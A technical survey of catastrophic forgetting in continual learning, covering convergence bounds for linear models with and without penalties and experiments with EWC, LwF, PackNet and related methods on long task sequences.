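Three years later, Evron and colleagues removed the dependence on the number of weights. They treat an entire cycle as a single step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly picks a loss at random and takes a gradient step on it. They replace the loss for task t with half the squared distance from θ to the task's solution set. The gradient of this substitute is the vector from the nearest point in the set to θ, so a step of size 1 against it lands on that nearest point, where training to convergence also ends. The actual loss on the task is at most R² times the substitute, where R is the largest factor by which any task's data matrix can stretch a vector.

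This let researchers use the existing theory of SGD, but most of it concerned smaller steps or the average of all the checkpoints. The average is easy to bound because, by Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths of the moves over a whole sequence add up to at most D², the squared distance from θ₀ to θ*. When the tasks come in random order, the length of each move is the model's distance from the solution set of a randomly chosen task. The expected squared distance, averaged over the T checkpoints where the moves start, is therefore at most D²/T. Dereziński and Dong (2026) give a short proof of this kind in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size*.

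But a developer deploys the last checkpoint, which could be worse than the average one. For the last checkpoint, Evron and colleagues proved a bound of order 1/T^(1/4), regardless of the number of weights or tasks. They also proved a bound of order 1/M^(1/4) for a single pass through M different tasks in random order. This was the first proof that a random order can prevent catastrophic forgetting without repeating tasks.

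The fourth-root bound falls very slowly, and several later results improved on it. Attia, Schliserman and colleagues reached 1/√T. In April 2026, Dereziński and Dong reached an exponent just above 3/4 and found that their method could not raise it beyond about 0.753. They were studying the Kaczmarz algorithm, which dates from 1937 and solves systems of linear equations. It picks one equation at a time and moves to the nearest point that satisfies it, as the linear model does when each task has one example.

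| Result for random orders | Rate | Increase in T that cuts the bound to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Evron and colleagues, 2022 | (d − r̄)/T | 10-fold |
| Evron and colleagues, 2025 | 1/T^(1/4) | 10,000-fold |
| Attia and colleagues, 2025 | 1/T^(1/2) | 100-fold |
| Dereziński and Dong, April 2026 | about 1/T^(3/4) | about 22-fold |
| Dereziński and Dong, June 2026 | 1/T | 10-fold |

The last row comes from *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026). In the proof, tasks are independent random draws, so deleting any one of T + 1 tasks leaves a sequence that is statistically the same as one of T tasks. The expected effect of one more cycle therefore equals the average effect of deleting one of the T + 1 tasks. The proof then shows that these T + 1 effects add up to at most 3D², however long the sequence is, so one more cycle can reduce the expected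 squared distance from θ* by at most 3D²/(T + 1). By Pythagoras' theorem, that reduction is also the expected squared distance to the next task's solution set, so it limits the model's error on a random task.

AI models produced this proof. Gemini proposed the key inequality but cited a theorem that doesn't exist. ChatGPT then proved the inequality, and Dereziński and Dong checked the proof. A second group has since derived the same rate by a different, simpler method, which is further reason to trust the result.

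### Whether the best rate needs a penalty

That second proof is from October 2026. Schliserman and Koren (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, also work out what the rate means for forgetting. Testing a model on tasks it has already seen differs from testing it on a fresh random task, because the seen tasks helped determine its weights. They adapt a lemma from the 2025 paper to show that expected forgetting is at most twice the expected loss on a fresh task one cycle earlier, plus a term of order 1/T. The result is

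expected forgetting ≤ 10R²D²/T

The bound applies to a linear model trained to convergence on each task, with no penalty and no stored data. The tasks must be drawn independently from one distribution, and a single set of weights must solve them all. The distribution may contain infinitely many tasks, so no task has to appear twice.

The loss in this bound is half the squared error, so no task's loss can exceed ½R²D². Because of its constant, the bound falls below this maximum only after twenty cycles. After fifty cycles, it still allows an average loss of 40% of the maximum, and after a thousand, 2%. These are worst-case limits, and typical forgetting could be much lower.

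Levinstein and colleagues had already reached the rate 1/T in 2025 with a penalty that grows over the sequence, but they left open whether the penalty was necessary. It is unnecessary for independent draws of jointly realizable regression tasks. Dereziński and Dong's June theorem implied this, since it covers projections for tasks with any number of examples, and the October paper states the result for forgetting explicitly.

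Levinstein and colleagues showed that no algorithm can guarantee an expected loss below order 1/T over the whole collection of T tasks, so no penalty can improve on the rate for new tasks either. To see why, suppose one task is unlike all the others. After T random draws, there is a 37% chance that the model has never seen it, and that task makes up 1/T of the average loss.

The question isn't settled for a single pass through a fixed list of tasks in random order. A task that has already appeared can't appear again, so the draws aren't independent and the October theorem doesn't apply. The rate proved in 2025 without a penalty is 1/M^(1/4), while Levinstein and colleagues proved a rate of (log M)/M with a penalty. The slower rate may only reflect a weaker proof, as it did for independent draws.

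### When tasks conflict or never return

Joint realizability fails when two tasks require different answers to the same input, however many weights the network has. A model that receives new facts in every cycle breaks the assumption whenever a fact changes, and so does one whose users want opposite things from the same prompt. Theorists often defend the assumption on the grounds that large networks have enough weights to fit almost anything, and Evron and colleagues add that very wide networks behave much like linear models during training.

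If the solution sets don't meet, forgetting may never fall. For example, if the solution sets are two parallel lines a distance of 1 apart, the weights alternate between them indefinitely, and the squared error on the previous task is always 1. When tasks conflict, Schliserman and Koren's bound on the loss on a random task has an extra term proportional to σ², here the average squared distance from the best compromise to the tasks' solution sets. If every cycle trains to convergence, this term doesn't shrink as T grows. Moving only part of the way to each solution set can reduce it, so restraining each cycle may be worthwhile when tasks conflict, even though the best rate for compatible tasks doesn't require it.

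The other condition is that future tasks resemble past ones. Forgetting falls with random tasks because each new one partly retrains the model on the earlier ones. In the fan of lines, the tasks are jointly realizable, but their direction changes steadily, so later tasks never correct the damage to the first. Data that shift gradually over a developer's fifty cycles may resemble the fan more than random draws.

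Even when both conditions hold, the guarantee applies only to the average loss across tasks. Multiplying the October bound by T shows that the expected losses on all the tasks seen so far sum to at most 10R²D², however long the sequence is. This is a strong result for a sequence of 10,000 tasks, but it would still allow the model to forget up to twenty of them completely.

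## Bounds on forgetting with a penalty

A penalty on the squared distance from the previous cycle's weights stops each cycle partway to the current task's solution set. In 2025, this allowed a proof that the loss falls as 1/T when compatible tasks come in random order. No one had yet proved this without a penalty. The penalty matters more when labels are noisy or tasks conflict, because its best strength then grows with the length of the sequence.

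### One penalized cycle as one gradient step

Levinstein and colleagues study linear regression in which cycle t minimizes

½‖Xₜθ − yₜ‖² + (λ/2)‖θ − θₜ₋₁‖²

The whole cycle, as mentioned earlier, is equivalent to a single gradient step on a substitute loss. Take a direction in which the task loss has curvature h. As in the one-weight model, the cycle moves the weights a fraction h/(h + λ) of the way to the task's solution. A gradient step of size 1 on a quadratic with curvature k moves them a fraction k of the way to its minimum. The two moves are identical if k = h/(h + λ). With that curvature in every direction, the substitute is

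f(θ) = ½(θ − zₜ)ᵀAₜ(θ − zₜ), with Aₜ = I − λ(XₜᵀXₜ + λI)⁻¹

where zₜ is any set of weights that solves task t.

Existing theory of SGD can then bound f, but a developer cares about the task loss. In a direction with curvature h, the task loss is (h + λ) times f. No curvature exceeds R², where R is again the most that any task's data matrix can stretch a vector, so the task loss is always between λf and (λ + R²)f. With R = 1 and λ = 3, it is between 3 and 4 times f, so lowering one reliably lowers the other. Without a penalty, it is between 0 and 1 times f, so f can be large even where the task loss is almost zero.

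The penalty also shortens the step. The largest curvature of f is q = R²/(R² + λ), which is 1 without a penalty and 0.25 at λ = 3R². The available bounds on the last checkpoint are weak for q = 1 and improve as q falls. With D again for the distance from θ₀ to the shared solution θ*, the bound for a constant penalty is

expected loss ≤ eR²D² / (2q(2 − q)Tᵖ), with p = 1 − q(1 − q/4)

The exponent p is 1/4 without a penalty, 0.77 at λ = 3R², and close to 1 for large λ. But a large λ also makes q small, so each cycle learns less, which raises the bound.

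### A constant penalty and a rising one

The loss in these results is half the squared error, averaged over every task in the collection, including any that the model hasn't seen. Tasks come in random order and can repeat. To balance the two effects of λ, Levinstein and colleagues set

λ = R²(ln T − 1), which gives expected loss ≤ 5R²D² ln T / T

They remove the logarithm with a penalty that rises during the sequence:

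λₜ = (13/3)R²(T + 1)/(T − t + 2), which gives expected loss ≤ 20R²D²/(T + 1)

The loss can never exceed 0.5R²D², so a bound is only informative below that.

| Penalty | λ for T = 100 | Bound for T = 100 | λ for T = 1,000 | Bound for T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, same method | 0 | 0.43R²D² | 0 | 0.24R²D² |
| Constant | 3.6R² | 0.23R²D² | 5.9R² | 0.035R²D² |
| Rising | 4.3R² to 219R² | 0.20R²D² | 4.3R² to 2,169R² | 0.020R²D² |

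After 100 cycles, the bounds for the constant and rising penalties still allow 46% and 40% of the maximum loss, respectively. After 1,000, they allow 7% and 4%. The rising schedule has the better rate, but this doesn't show that it works better in practice. The factor of 5 makes the constant-penalty bound loose. For the same λ, the more detailed formula above gives 0.090R²D² after 100 cycles and 0.013R²D² after 1,000. Using that formula for the constant penalty, the rising schedule has the lower bound only after about 40,000 cycles.

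The lower bound of order 1/T from the previous section has a small constant. With R = D = 1, the proof constructs tasks on which the expected loss is at least 1/(16T), about 1/320 of the rising schedule's upper bound. Both bounds scale as 1/T, but the true worst case could be anywhere between them.

A penalized cycle doesn't bring the task's loss to zero, so later tasks can lower it further and make forgetting negative. Levinstein and colleagues therefore also bound the average loss on the tasks seen so far, which falls as 1/T under the rising schedule. No schedule of an unweighted penalty can guarantee a faster rate. In their counterexample, one task appears only once, and the model doesn't fully solve it then.

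The same bounds apply if the developer limits the number of gradient steps per cycle instead of adding a penalty. With steps of size 0.001/R² and T = 100, the rising schedule corresponds to about 231 steps in the first cycle and 5 in the last.

A penalty has a clearer advantage when tasks repeat in a fixed order. Levinstein and colleagues report that Cai and Diakonikolas's analysis gives a rate of M√(log(T/M))/T for M tasks, with λ = 2MR²√(ln(T/M)). Without a penalty, the worst case is at least of order M²/T. Ignoring constants, ten tasks and 1,000 cycles give 0.02 with the penalty and 0.1 without it, and the gap widens with more tasks. The guarantee only becomes useful after many passes through the list, so it is of little use for fifty cycles whose tasks never repeat.

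### Why a growing penalty can help here

A growing penalty achieves the best possible rate here, even though EWC stopped learning new kitchens when its summed penalty became too strong. One reason is that all the tasks here share a solution, so as the model approaches it, less remains to be learned and smaller steps are enough. The kitchens weren't guaranteed to share a solution, and a new kitchen could require features that the network hadn't learned.

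The stiffness also grows differently. An accumulated penalty with equal curvatures moves the weights 1/t of the way to the new optimum. The rising schedule keeps the steps longer for most of the sequence and shortens them sharply at the end. For T = 100, these are the steps in the steepest direction:

| Cycle | Accumulated penalty | Rising schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 19% |
| 50 | 2% | 11% |
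| 100 | 1% | 0.5% |

From cycle 6 to cycle 97, the schedule takes longer steps than the accumulated penalty does. The formula gives an infinite penalty at cycle T + 2, so the developer has to know T in advance, and the schedule doesn't suit a product that is updated indefinitely.

Saturation can occur even when the bound is optimal. If the hundredth task is unlike all the others, the last cycle lowers the loss on it by less than 1%. This hardly affects the bound, because that task is only 1% of the average, but a developer who ran the cycle to teach the model that task would still consider the cycle a failure.

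### When tasks conflict or labels are noisy

If tasks have different solutions, a constant penalty lets the weights keep moving towards whichever tasks came last. The one-weight model shows what this implies for λ. Let each task's optimum vary independently around a common centre with standard deviation s, and let the centre be a distance D from θ₀. After T cycles, the expected squared distance from the centre is approximately

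D²ρ²ᵀ + s²h/(h + 2λ), with ρ = λ/(h + λ)

The first term is the distance the weight hasn't covered yet, and the second comes from the scatter of recent tasks. Raising λ increases the first and reduces the second. For long sequences, the sum is smallest near

λ = 2hT / ln(4TD²/s²)

so the best constant penalty grows almost in proportion to the number of cycles. With h = D = s = 1, the typical distances from the centre are as follows:

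| Penalty | After 50 cycles | After 1,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 9 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Best constant λ (19 for 50 cycles, 241 for 1,000) | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Accumulated penalty (running mean) | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, prove a law of the same form for models with many weights, random inputs and noisy labels. Label noise adds to the scatter between tasks. They measure the average squared distance from the final weights to the true weights of every task so far. When the true weights differ between tasks, this average eventually rises with T under any constant penalty, because the final model is closest to the most recent tasks, which make up a shrinking share of the total. Their formula implies that the rise levels off.

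The same analysis shows that, without a penalty, each cycle fits the noise in its own labels, and the resulting error doesn't shrink however many tasks follow. With noise of variance 1, 50 weights and 30 examples per task, as in one of their experiments, the error settles at about 2.6. However, if there is no noise and every task has the same true weights, the best penalty is zero. Levinstein and colleagues derived their positive λ for the worst case over arbitrary data, whereas this result is for an average over random data.

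Karpel and colleagues also tested the law on noisy handwritten-digit tasks, using a linear model and a small neural network. The best λ grew roughly as T/ln T for both. They suggest tuning λ on a short sequence and scaling it linearly with the number of tasks, so going from 10 tasks to 1,000 would multiply λ by 100. T/ln T would multiply it by only 33, but they prefer the linear rule because other quantities inside the logarithm may matter more than T. Each of their tasks used the same 500 images with different labels, so it's uncertain whether the rule would hold when the inputs also change.

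### Forgetting and failure to learn

With noisy labels, a penalty can fail through forgetting or through intransigence, which is failure to learn. Li, Wu and Braverman (2023), in *Fixed Design Analysis of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, separate these failures exactly for two regression tasks with the same true weights. Forgetting is the increase in the first task's loss during the second cycle. Intransigence is the second task's final excess loss plus the first task's excess loss at the end of its own cycle. The two add up to the final model's total excess loss.

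Consider a model with two weights. The first task has curvature 1 in the first weight and 0.01 in the second, and the second task has the reverse. Each task therefore contains good information about one weight and poor information about the other. Their formulas give these values, in units of the noise variance divided by the number of examples:

| Penalty in the second cycle | Forgetting | Failure to learn | Total |
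|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 4 | 102 |
| 0.1 on both weights | −0.3 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 1 on both weights | −0.8 | 27.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 on the first weight, 0.01 on the second | −1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Without a penalty, training on the second task replaces a good estimate of the first weight with a very noisy one. A penalty of 1 protects that weight but also holds the second weight near a poor estimate. A moderate penalty works fairly well, though Li and colleagues construct a pair of tasks so dissimilar that no unweighted penalty works. In the last row, each weight's penalty matches its curvature in the first task. The total of 2.0 equals that of a model trained on both datasets at once.

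Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning*, extend this to any number of tasks. The best penalty matrix before task t is

(n₁Σ₁ + … + nₜ₋₁Σₜ₋₁ + P₀)/nₜ

where nₜ is the number of examples in task t and Σₜ is the covariance matrix of its inputs, which in linear regression equals the Fisher information up to the noise level. P₀ represents what the starting weights are worth. In each direction it is the noise variance divided by the squared distance between the starting weight and the true one, so a good starting model gets a stiff penalty from the beginning. If P₀ is negligible and all tasks have the same number of examples, this is online EWC without decay (γ = 1), using the full matrix. The error falls with every informative task, and the order of the tasks doesn't affect the final error.

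In simulations with 20 tasks, 200 weights and 150 examples per task, the summed penalty (without P₀) came close to the result of pooling all the data. An unweighted penalty improved more slowly, and barely improved when the input covariance varied between tasks.

The theorem assumes that the tasks share their true weights and that their covariance matrices have the same eigenvectors. Without the second assumption, some choice of penalties still prevents the error from rising. Zhao and colleagues don't analyse tasks with different true weights, but they expect an extra error term when the weights are close and possible failure when they are far apart.

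Zhao and colleagues recommend a growing penalty because, in their setting, it averages out label noise as evidence accumulates. Levinstein and colleagues also recommend one, but their setting has no noise, and the penalty instead limits how much each task disturbs the others.

### The full Fisher matrix

*Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2023) proves that in jointly realizable linear regression, a penalty weighted by the full sum of Fisher matrices from earlier tasks prevents forgetting entirely. This penalty adds up the squared changes in the model's predictions on all old examples. Suppose the last checkpoint solves every earlier task. Moving to θ*, which solves all the tasks, would then change none of those predictions, so the penalty and the new task's loss are both zero at θ*. Any weights that minimize the loss plus the penalty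 must therefore also have zero loss on the new task and leave every old prediction unchanged.

In the fan of lines from the previous section, this penalty would bring the weights to θ* at the second task and keep them there. The drawback is the memory needed to store the matrix, which has one entry for every pair of weights, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion weights. Storing only its diagonal takes much less memory, but a diagonal penalty can be positive at θ* even when no old prediction changes, and then the proof no longer works.

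The guarantee also fails for linear classification, even with the full matrix. Regression fixes each prediction at one value, while classification only requires each score to be on the correct side of a threshold. Evron and colleagues study the limit of a very weak penalty, where each cycle moves the rescaled weights to the nearest point at which every current example has a score of at least 1.

For example, let the first task have two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with positive labels. Training ends at the weights (1, 1), where both scores are 1. The Fisher matrix is then proportional to the identity, so the weighted penalty is just the ordinary squared distance. The second task has one example, (−1, 0.5), also positive. The nearest weights that give it a score of 1 are (−0.2, 1.6), and these misclassify (1, 0). The weights (1, 4) would classify all three examples correctly, but they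 raise the score of (0, 1) from 1 to 4, and the penalty grows with this increase even though it is harmless. The squared distance from (1, 1) is 9 for the weights that classify everything correctly and only 1.8 for the weights that misclassify (1, 0).

This failure is less likely when the model has many more weights than old examples, because the weights can then change in directions that don't affect those examples' scores.

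Changing the strength of the penalty over time is also riskier in classification. Evron and colleagues show that if the strength falls extremely fast, for instance by squaring a very small λ in every cycle, the model may never reach a joint solution, even when two compatible tasks alternate forever. If it rises similarly fast, the weights can end up more than twice as large as those of the smallest joint solution, which can't happen with a constant penalty. Milder schedules have no effect in this limit. These examples don't contradict the rising schedule for regression, but they are a reason not to assume it works equally well for classifiers.

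### Bounds that don't assume a linear model

PAC-Bayes theory bounds the loss of a probability distribution over models instead of a single model. Friedman and Meir (2024), in *Data-dependent and Oracle Bounds on Forgetting in Continual Learning*, use it to bound forgetting for any kind of model and any training method. Let Q be the distribution after the old task and Q′ the distribution after the new one. In this report's notation, with β for the strength of the KL penalty, their basic result is

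L_old(Q′) ≤ L_new(Q′) + β KL(Q′ ‖ Q) + β log E_Q[exp((L_old − L_new)/β)]

Here L_old is the expected loss on fresh examples of the old task, and L_new is the training loss on the new one. A developer who trains with a KL penalty towards the last checkpoint minimizes the first two terms, except that the KL in the bound compares distributions over models instead of outputs. The third term measures how much the two tasks differ in which models do well on them, and training on the new task can't change it.

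Suppose Q contains only two models. Model A has 90% of the probability, with a loss of 0.05 on the old task and 0.60 on the new. Model B has the other 10%, with losses of 0.30 and 0.10. If training raises B's probability to 90%, the divergence is 1.76 nats. At β = 0.1, the three terms are 0.15, 0.176 and −0.030, so the bound is 0.296. The actual loss on the old task rises from 0.075 to 0.275. The bound is tight here, but calculating it requires knowing how well the old models do on the old task.

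In the version of the bound for many tasks, the only KL term measures divergence from the last checkpoint, however long the sequence. The disagreement term contains that checkpoint's losses on every earlier task, so it would be large if the model had already forgotten the first task by then. The bound therefore doesn't rule out forgetting that builds up over many small steps.

Friedman and Meir also relate forgetting to how well a model does on a new task before training on it. They consider a Gibbs posterior, which weights each model by an exponential of its negative training loss. With unlimited data and two tasks that are equally hard for an untrained model, the old task's loss after the second cycle is at most the new task's loss before that cycle. A high initial loss on new data could therefore be a warning sign of forgetting. The bound covers one pair of tasks, and forgetting can still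 accumulate gradually over a long sequence, as in the fan of lines.

### What the theorems leave unlimited

These theorems all limit the loss on tasks in the sequence or in the collection it draws from. None is meant to keep the model close to the original, and some of the recommended penalties are designed to let it move away. In the one-weight example, the best constant penalty for 50 cycles lets the weight move 92% of the way from θ₀ to the tasks' common centre. A developer who wanted to keep the model near θ₀ would need a different penalty.

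Even when joint realizability limits drift in weights to 2D, a model can satisfy every bound here while losing an ability that no task tests. Let the original weights be (0, 0), and let every task require an output of 1 for the input (1, 0). With a rolling penalty, the weights approach (1, 0), and the loss on the tasks approaches zero. Suppose the original model gave the correct output of 0 for the input (0.6, 0.8). Its output for this input now approaches 0.6, and nothing in the training objective opposes the change. The weights (1, −0.75) would give the correct output for both inputs. Training with the full Fisher penalty would reach them if the developer included the old example in the penalty's sum from the start, but the developer would have to know which abilities need protection.

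## Long task sequences in image classification and reinforcement learning

The theorems on forgetting mostly concern linear models, so researchers have to find out by experiment what a penalty does to a deep network over many rounds. The longest sequences come from image classification and simulated robotics, where tasks are small enough to train on dozens or even thousands in a row.

### Fifty scrambled digit tasks

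Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained one small network on 50 tasks. Each task was a scrambled version of the same handwritten digits, as in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' test of EWC. The tasks were therefore equally hard and had little in common. The answers were always the digits 0 to 9, so one output layer could serve every task without a task label.

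The experiments compared the original EWC, which has a separate penalty for each task, with a single penalty centred on the newest weights. They also compared the usual diagonal curvature with a Kronecker-factored version, which describes the interactions within a layer using two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For a layer of 100 by 100 weights, the full curvature matrix has 100 million entries, the two factors together have 20,000 and the diagonal has 10,000.

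With the Kronecker-factored penalty, average accuracy was still above 90% after 50 tasks, almost as high as when training on all the data at once. The diagonal versions did much worse. The single penalty also did better than the separate ones, particularly with diagonal curvature, which supports Huszár's objection to separate penalties.

The value of λ determined whether the network did worse on early or late tasks. At λ = 1, the value implied by the Bayesian derivation, it learned the newest task well but gradually forgot the first. At λ = 100, it remembered the first task but couldn't learn new ones well. At λ = 3, the Kronecker-factored version did about equally well on the first task and new ones, but Ritter and colleagues found no value that achieved this balance with diagonal curvature.

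Old curvature estimates may become less accurate as the weights move. However, recomputing the curvature of every past task at the newest weights, which requires the old data, made no significant difference to accuracy. This is reassuring for methods that store a sum of curvature estimates, although a weaker penalty would let the weights move further and might make the old estimates less accurate.

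### Fifty alphabets

*Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018) trained a network on 50 alphabets from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The network trained for 2,500 steps on each alphabet and went through the list five times in the same order. The training method was given the boundaries between alphabets.

The Progress & Compress paper tests its method against EWC, online EWC, and learning without forgetting (LwF). Before training on a new task, LwF records the current model's outputs on the new inputs, then penalizes departures from them. This is much like a KL penalty whose reference is reset to the latest checkpoint before each task. Progress & Compress trains a second network on each new task without a penalty. The main network then learns to imitate the second one while online EWC protects the older tasks.

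| Method | Accuracy on all alphabets after one pass | After five passes | Parameters stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without a penalty | 26.2% | 60.7% | 0.2 million |
| LwF | 62.1% | 66.5% | 0.2 million |
| EWC, separate penalties | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
| Online EWC | 70.0% | 79.2% | 0.4 million |
| Progress & Compress | 70.3% | 82.8% | 0.7 million |
| A separate model for each alphabet | 88.3% | – | 5.7 million |

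LwF preserved the first alphabet very well for up to five tasks but not over longer sequences. Its average accuracy peaked at 72.2% after the second pass and then declined, as one would expect from a rolling anchor.

The best decay factor for online EWC was 0.95. When training returned to an alphabet, that alphabet's original contribution to the penalty had decayed to about 8% of its initial size, so much of the later improvement probably came from the repeated training. Schwarz and colleagues note that allowing more forgetting can raise the final score when tasks repeat. The one-pass column is therefore a better guide for developers whose tasks don't repeat.

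Schwarz and colleagues also measured how well a network learned a new Atari game after training on one to five others. EWC reached about half the score of a network trained on that game alone, and they concluded that the accumulated Fisher penalties constrain the network too much. However, EWC reached 55% of the single-game score after one earlier game and 54% after five. If accumulation were the main cause, the score should have fallen with each added game, so the first penalty seems to have caused most of the loss.

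### Robot tasks

*Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as hammering a nail or closing a window. The network trains on the tasks in turn, for a million steps each, and then repeats the sequence. It has a separate output layer for each of the 20 training periods, so the layer in use always identifies the current task.

Their EWC used the full undecayed sum, centred on the latest weights, and protected only the network that chooses actions. They compared it with PackNet, which reserves a fixed share of the weights for each task and then freezes those weights, and with a replay method that kept all past experience. The scores are success rates at the end of training, averaged over all tasks.

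| Method | 10 tasks, standard order | Same 10 tasks twice | 10 tasks, random orders | 30 tasks, random orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Full replay | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| EWC | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| PackNet | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The 30 tasks include only six of the original ten, so the last two columns give a rough idea of the effect of length. EWC solved the equivalent of 5.3 out of 10 tasks and 13.2 out of 30, while PackNet solved 7.2 and 21. If the two sets were equally hard, each of the 20 extra tasks added about 0.4 solved tasks for EWC and 0.7 for PackNet.

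EWC forgot very little on the 20-task sequence, losing only about 0.02 per task, but its learning slowed when the ten tasks were repeated. Wołczyk and colleagues compared each learning curve with that of a network starting from scratch, scoring equal speed as 0 and slower learning as negative. EWC averaged 0.05 over the first ten tasks. On the second pass, its score fell on all ten, by an average of 0.40.

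Fine-tuning without a penalty also scored 0.23 lower on the second pass, so a stiffer penalty can't be the whole explanation. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the network may have lost some of its plasticity, or that the setup may have hindered exploration. Replay's weak results are also surprising, since stored data usually help. The researchers suspect that the network that predicts future rewards had trouble learning from old and new tasks together.

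Later scores may not be directly comparable with these. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same sequence but a newer version of the environments. In the older version, which Continual World uses, the robot's observations didn't always contain enough information to predict what would happen next.

### Hundreds of tasks that recur

In *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lesort, Ostapenko and colleagues (2022) trained a network without the penalty on sequences of 500 to 1,000 tasks. Each task used a few classes drawn at random from an image dataset. With two of CIFAR-10's ten classes per task, for example, each class returned about every five tasks. The network had one output layer for all the classes, and they tested it on the whole dataset without giving it the task label.

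The network seemed to forget everything over the first few tasks, as in short benchmarks, but its overall accuracy rose over hundreds of tasks. On handwritten digits, it came close to the accuracy of ordinary training on all classes at once. The most reliable setup used plain gradient descent without momentum and left the outputs for absent classes unchanged. These results in deep networks essentially match the theoretical result for tasks in random order.

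The result depends strongly on how often a class reappears. In another experiment, each task contained ten of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, and some classes appeared in tasks much more often than others. The table shows accuracy over the last 100 of 1,000 tasks.

| How often a class appears | Narrowest network | Network 16 times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 tasks | 41.4% | 45.9% |
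| Once in 10 to 100 tasks | 15.4% | 32.0% |
| Once in 100 to 1,000 tasks | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Less than once in 1,000 tasks | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Many classes in the last row may never have appeared, but the network almost completely forgot those in the third row even though they appeared up to ten times. Wider networks helped mainly with classes of intermediate frequency. In a sequence of fifty cycles, repetition would probably do little to protect an ability that is used only once or twice in the data.

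Some of what looks like forgetting is easy to reverse. Lesort and colleagues trained a network on five classes and then on a series of unrelated tasks with scrambled images. Accuracy on the original classes collapsed while the network trained on the other tasks, even when the original classes returned every five tasks. But retraining on those classes for a single pass through the data restored much of the accuracy. This recovery weakened only slowly as the number of unrelated tasks grew, and it improved over time if the original classes kept returning.

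Replay can supplement the classes that appear less often. Lesort and colleagues stored 200 images per class and replayed only classes that appeared every 10 to 100 tasks, which increased computation by 21%. Replaying every class seen so far would have increased it by 873%. Their selective replay did better than random replay with the same amount of computation, although the evidence is modest (p = 0.04 over ten runs). They left testing EWC and similar methods on these sequences to future work, so it remains unclear whether a penalty would help or hurt when most of the data return anyway.

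### Networks that gradually stop learning

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023; final version in *Nature*, 2024) presents experiments that measure only how well a network learns each new task, without testing whether it remembers earlier ones. Each task required the network to tell apart two classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Accuracy on the current task fell from 89% early in the sequence to 77% on the 2,000th task, so the error rate more than doubled. By then, the deep network did no better than a linear one.

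This decline occurred even without a regularization penalty, across many network architectures and optimizers, and common training techniques such as dropout and batch normalization didn't prevent it. L2 regularization, which penalizes the squared size of the weights, reduced the decline substantially, and combining it with small random changes to the weights worked even better. Continual backpropagation, which resets a small fraction of the least-used units after every example, appeared to preserve plasticity indefinitely.

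L2 regularization always pulls the weights towards zero and uses no information about earlier tasks, so its benefit can't come from preserving what the network learned from them. Accumulated penalties can stop a network from learning, but a mild pull towards a fixed point can help it keep learning for thousands of tasks.

### A pull towards the initial weights

*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) proposes moving that anchor from zero to the network's initial weights, θ₀. The method is called L2 Init, and at every step it minimizes

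L(θ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

As in Bonnet and colleagues' method, a weight that the data no longer constrain drifts back to its initial value and is then available for a later task.

A one-weight example shows why a mild pull can be enough. Suppose the weight starts at 0, the task's optimum is 1 and the curvature of its loss is 1. At λ = 0.01, the weight settles at 0.98, so the penalty hardly interferes with the task. If later tasks don't use the weight, each gradient step at a learning rate of 0.01 reduces its distance from 0 by 0.02%, which halves the distance after about 3,500 steps.

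Ordinary L2 regularization pulls weights toward zero, which is less useful than pulling them toward their random initial values, as L2 Init does. If all the weights into and out of a unit are zero, the unit has no effect on the output, and gradient descent may be unable to bring it back into use. Random initial weights avoid this problem. The paper reports that L2 Init significantly reduces the loss of plasticity compared with ordinary L2 regularization.

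This evidence is encouraging but indirect for drift from an original model. The initial weights in these experiments are random, so returning to them preserves no earlier ability, and success means learning the next task rather than remembering old ones. If θ₀ were a pretrained model, the same pull toward θ₀ would slowly undo any change that recent data no longer supported, including useful changes.

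### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Long sequences are still unusual. Tomilin and colleagues observe that most benchmarks for continual reinforcement learning have about 5 to 15 tasks, because simulators are slow and researchers must keep retesting old tasks. Sequences in image classification are similarly short. *Re-Evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation* (2026) compares EWC with several replay methods on sequences of 5 to 20 tasks. In robotics, *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (October 2026) still uses EWC and LwF as baselines, on sequences of ten simulated tasks and five real ones.

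Few recent studies go beyond 50 tasks. Results from Tomilin and colleagues on 100 kitchens, and from Bonnet and colleagues on 200 scrambled-digit tasks, favour penalties that protect old tasks less over time.

The results for replay are less clear. A-GEM, a method that uses stored examples to block updates that would harm old tasks, scored 0.07 on Continual World's 20-task sequence, about as badly as fine-tuning. On 20 of the simplest kitchens it scored 1.17, compared with 0.05 for fine-tuning and 1.61 for online EWC. PackNet did best in both studies, but it requires the number of tasks in advance and the identity of the current task.

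### How short benchmarks mislead

Ritter et al., Schwarz et al. and Wołczyk et al. all chose λ based on the average score over the whole sequence. A developer in the third of fifty cycles can't do this, because the data for the remaining 47 don't exist yet. The published scores therefore show what a penalty can achieve when λ is chosen in hindsight.

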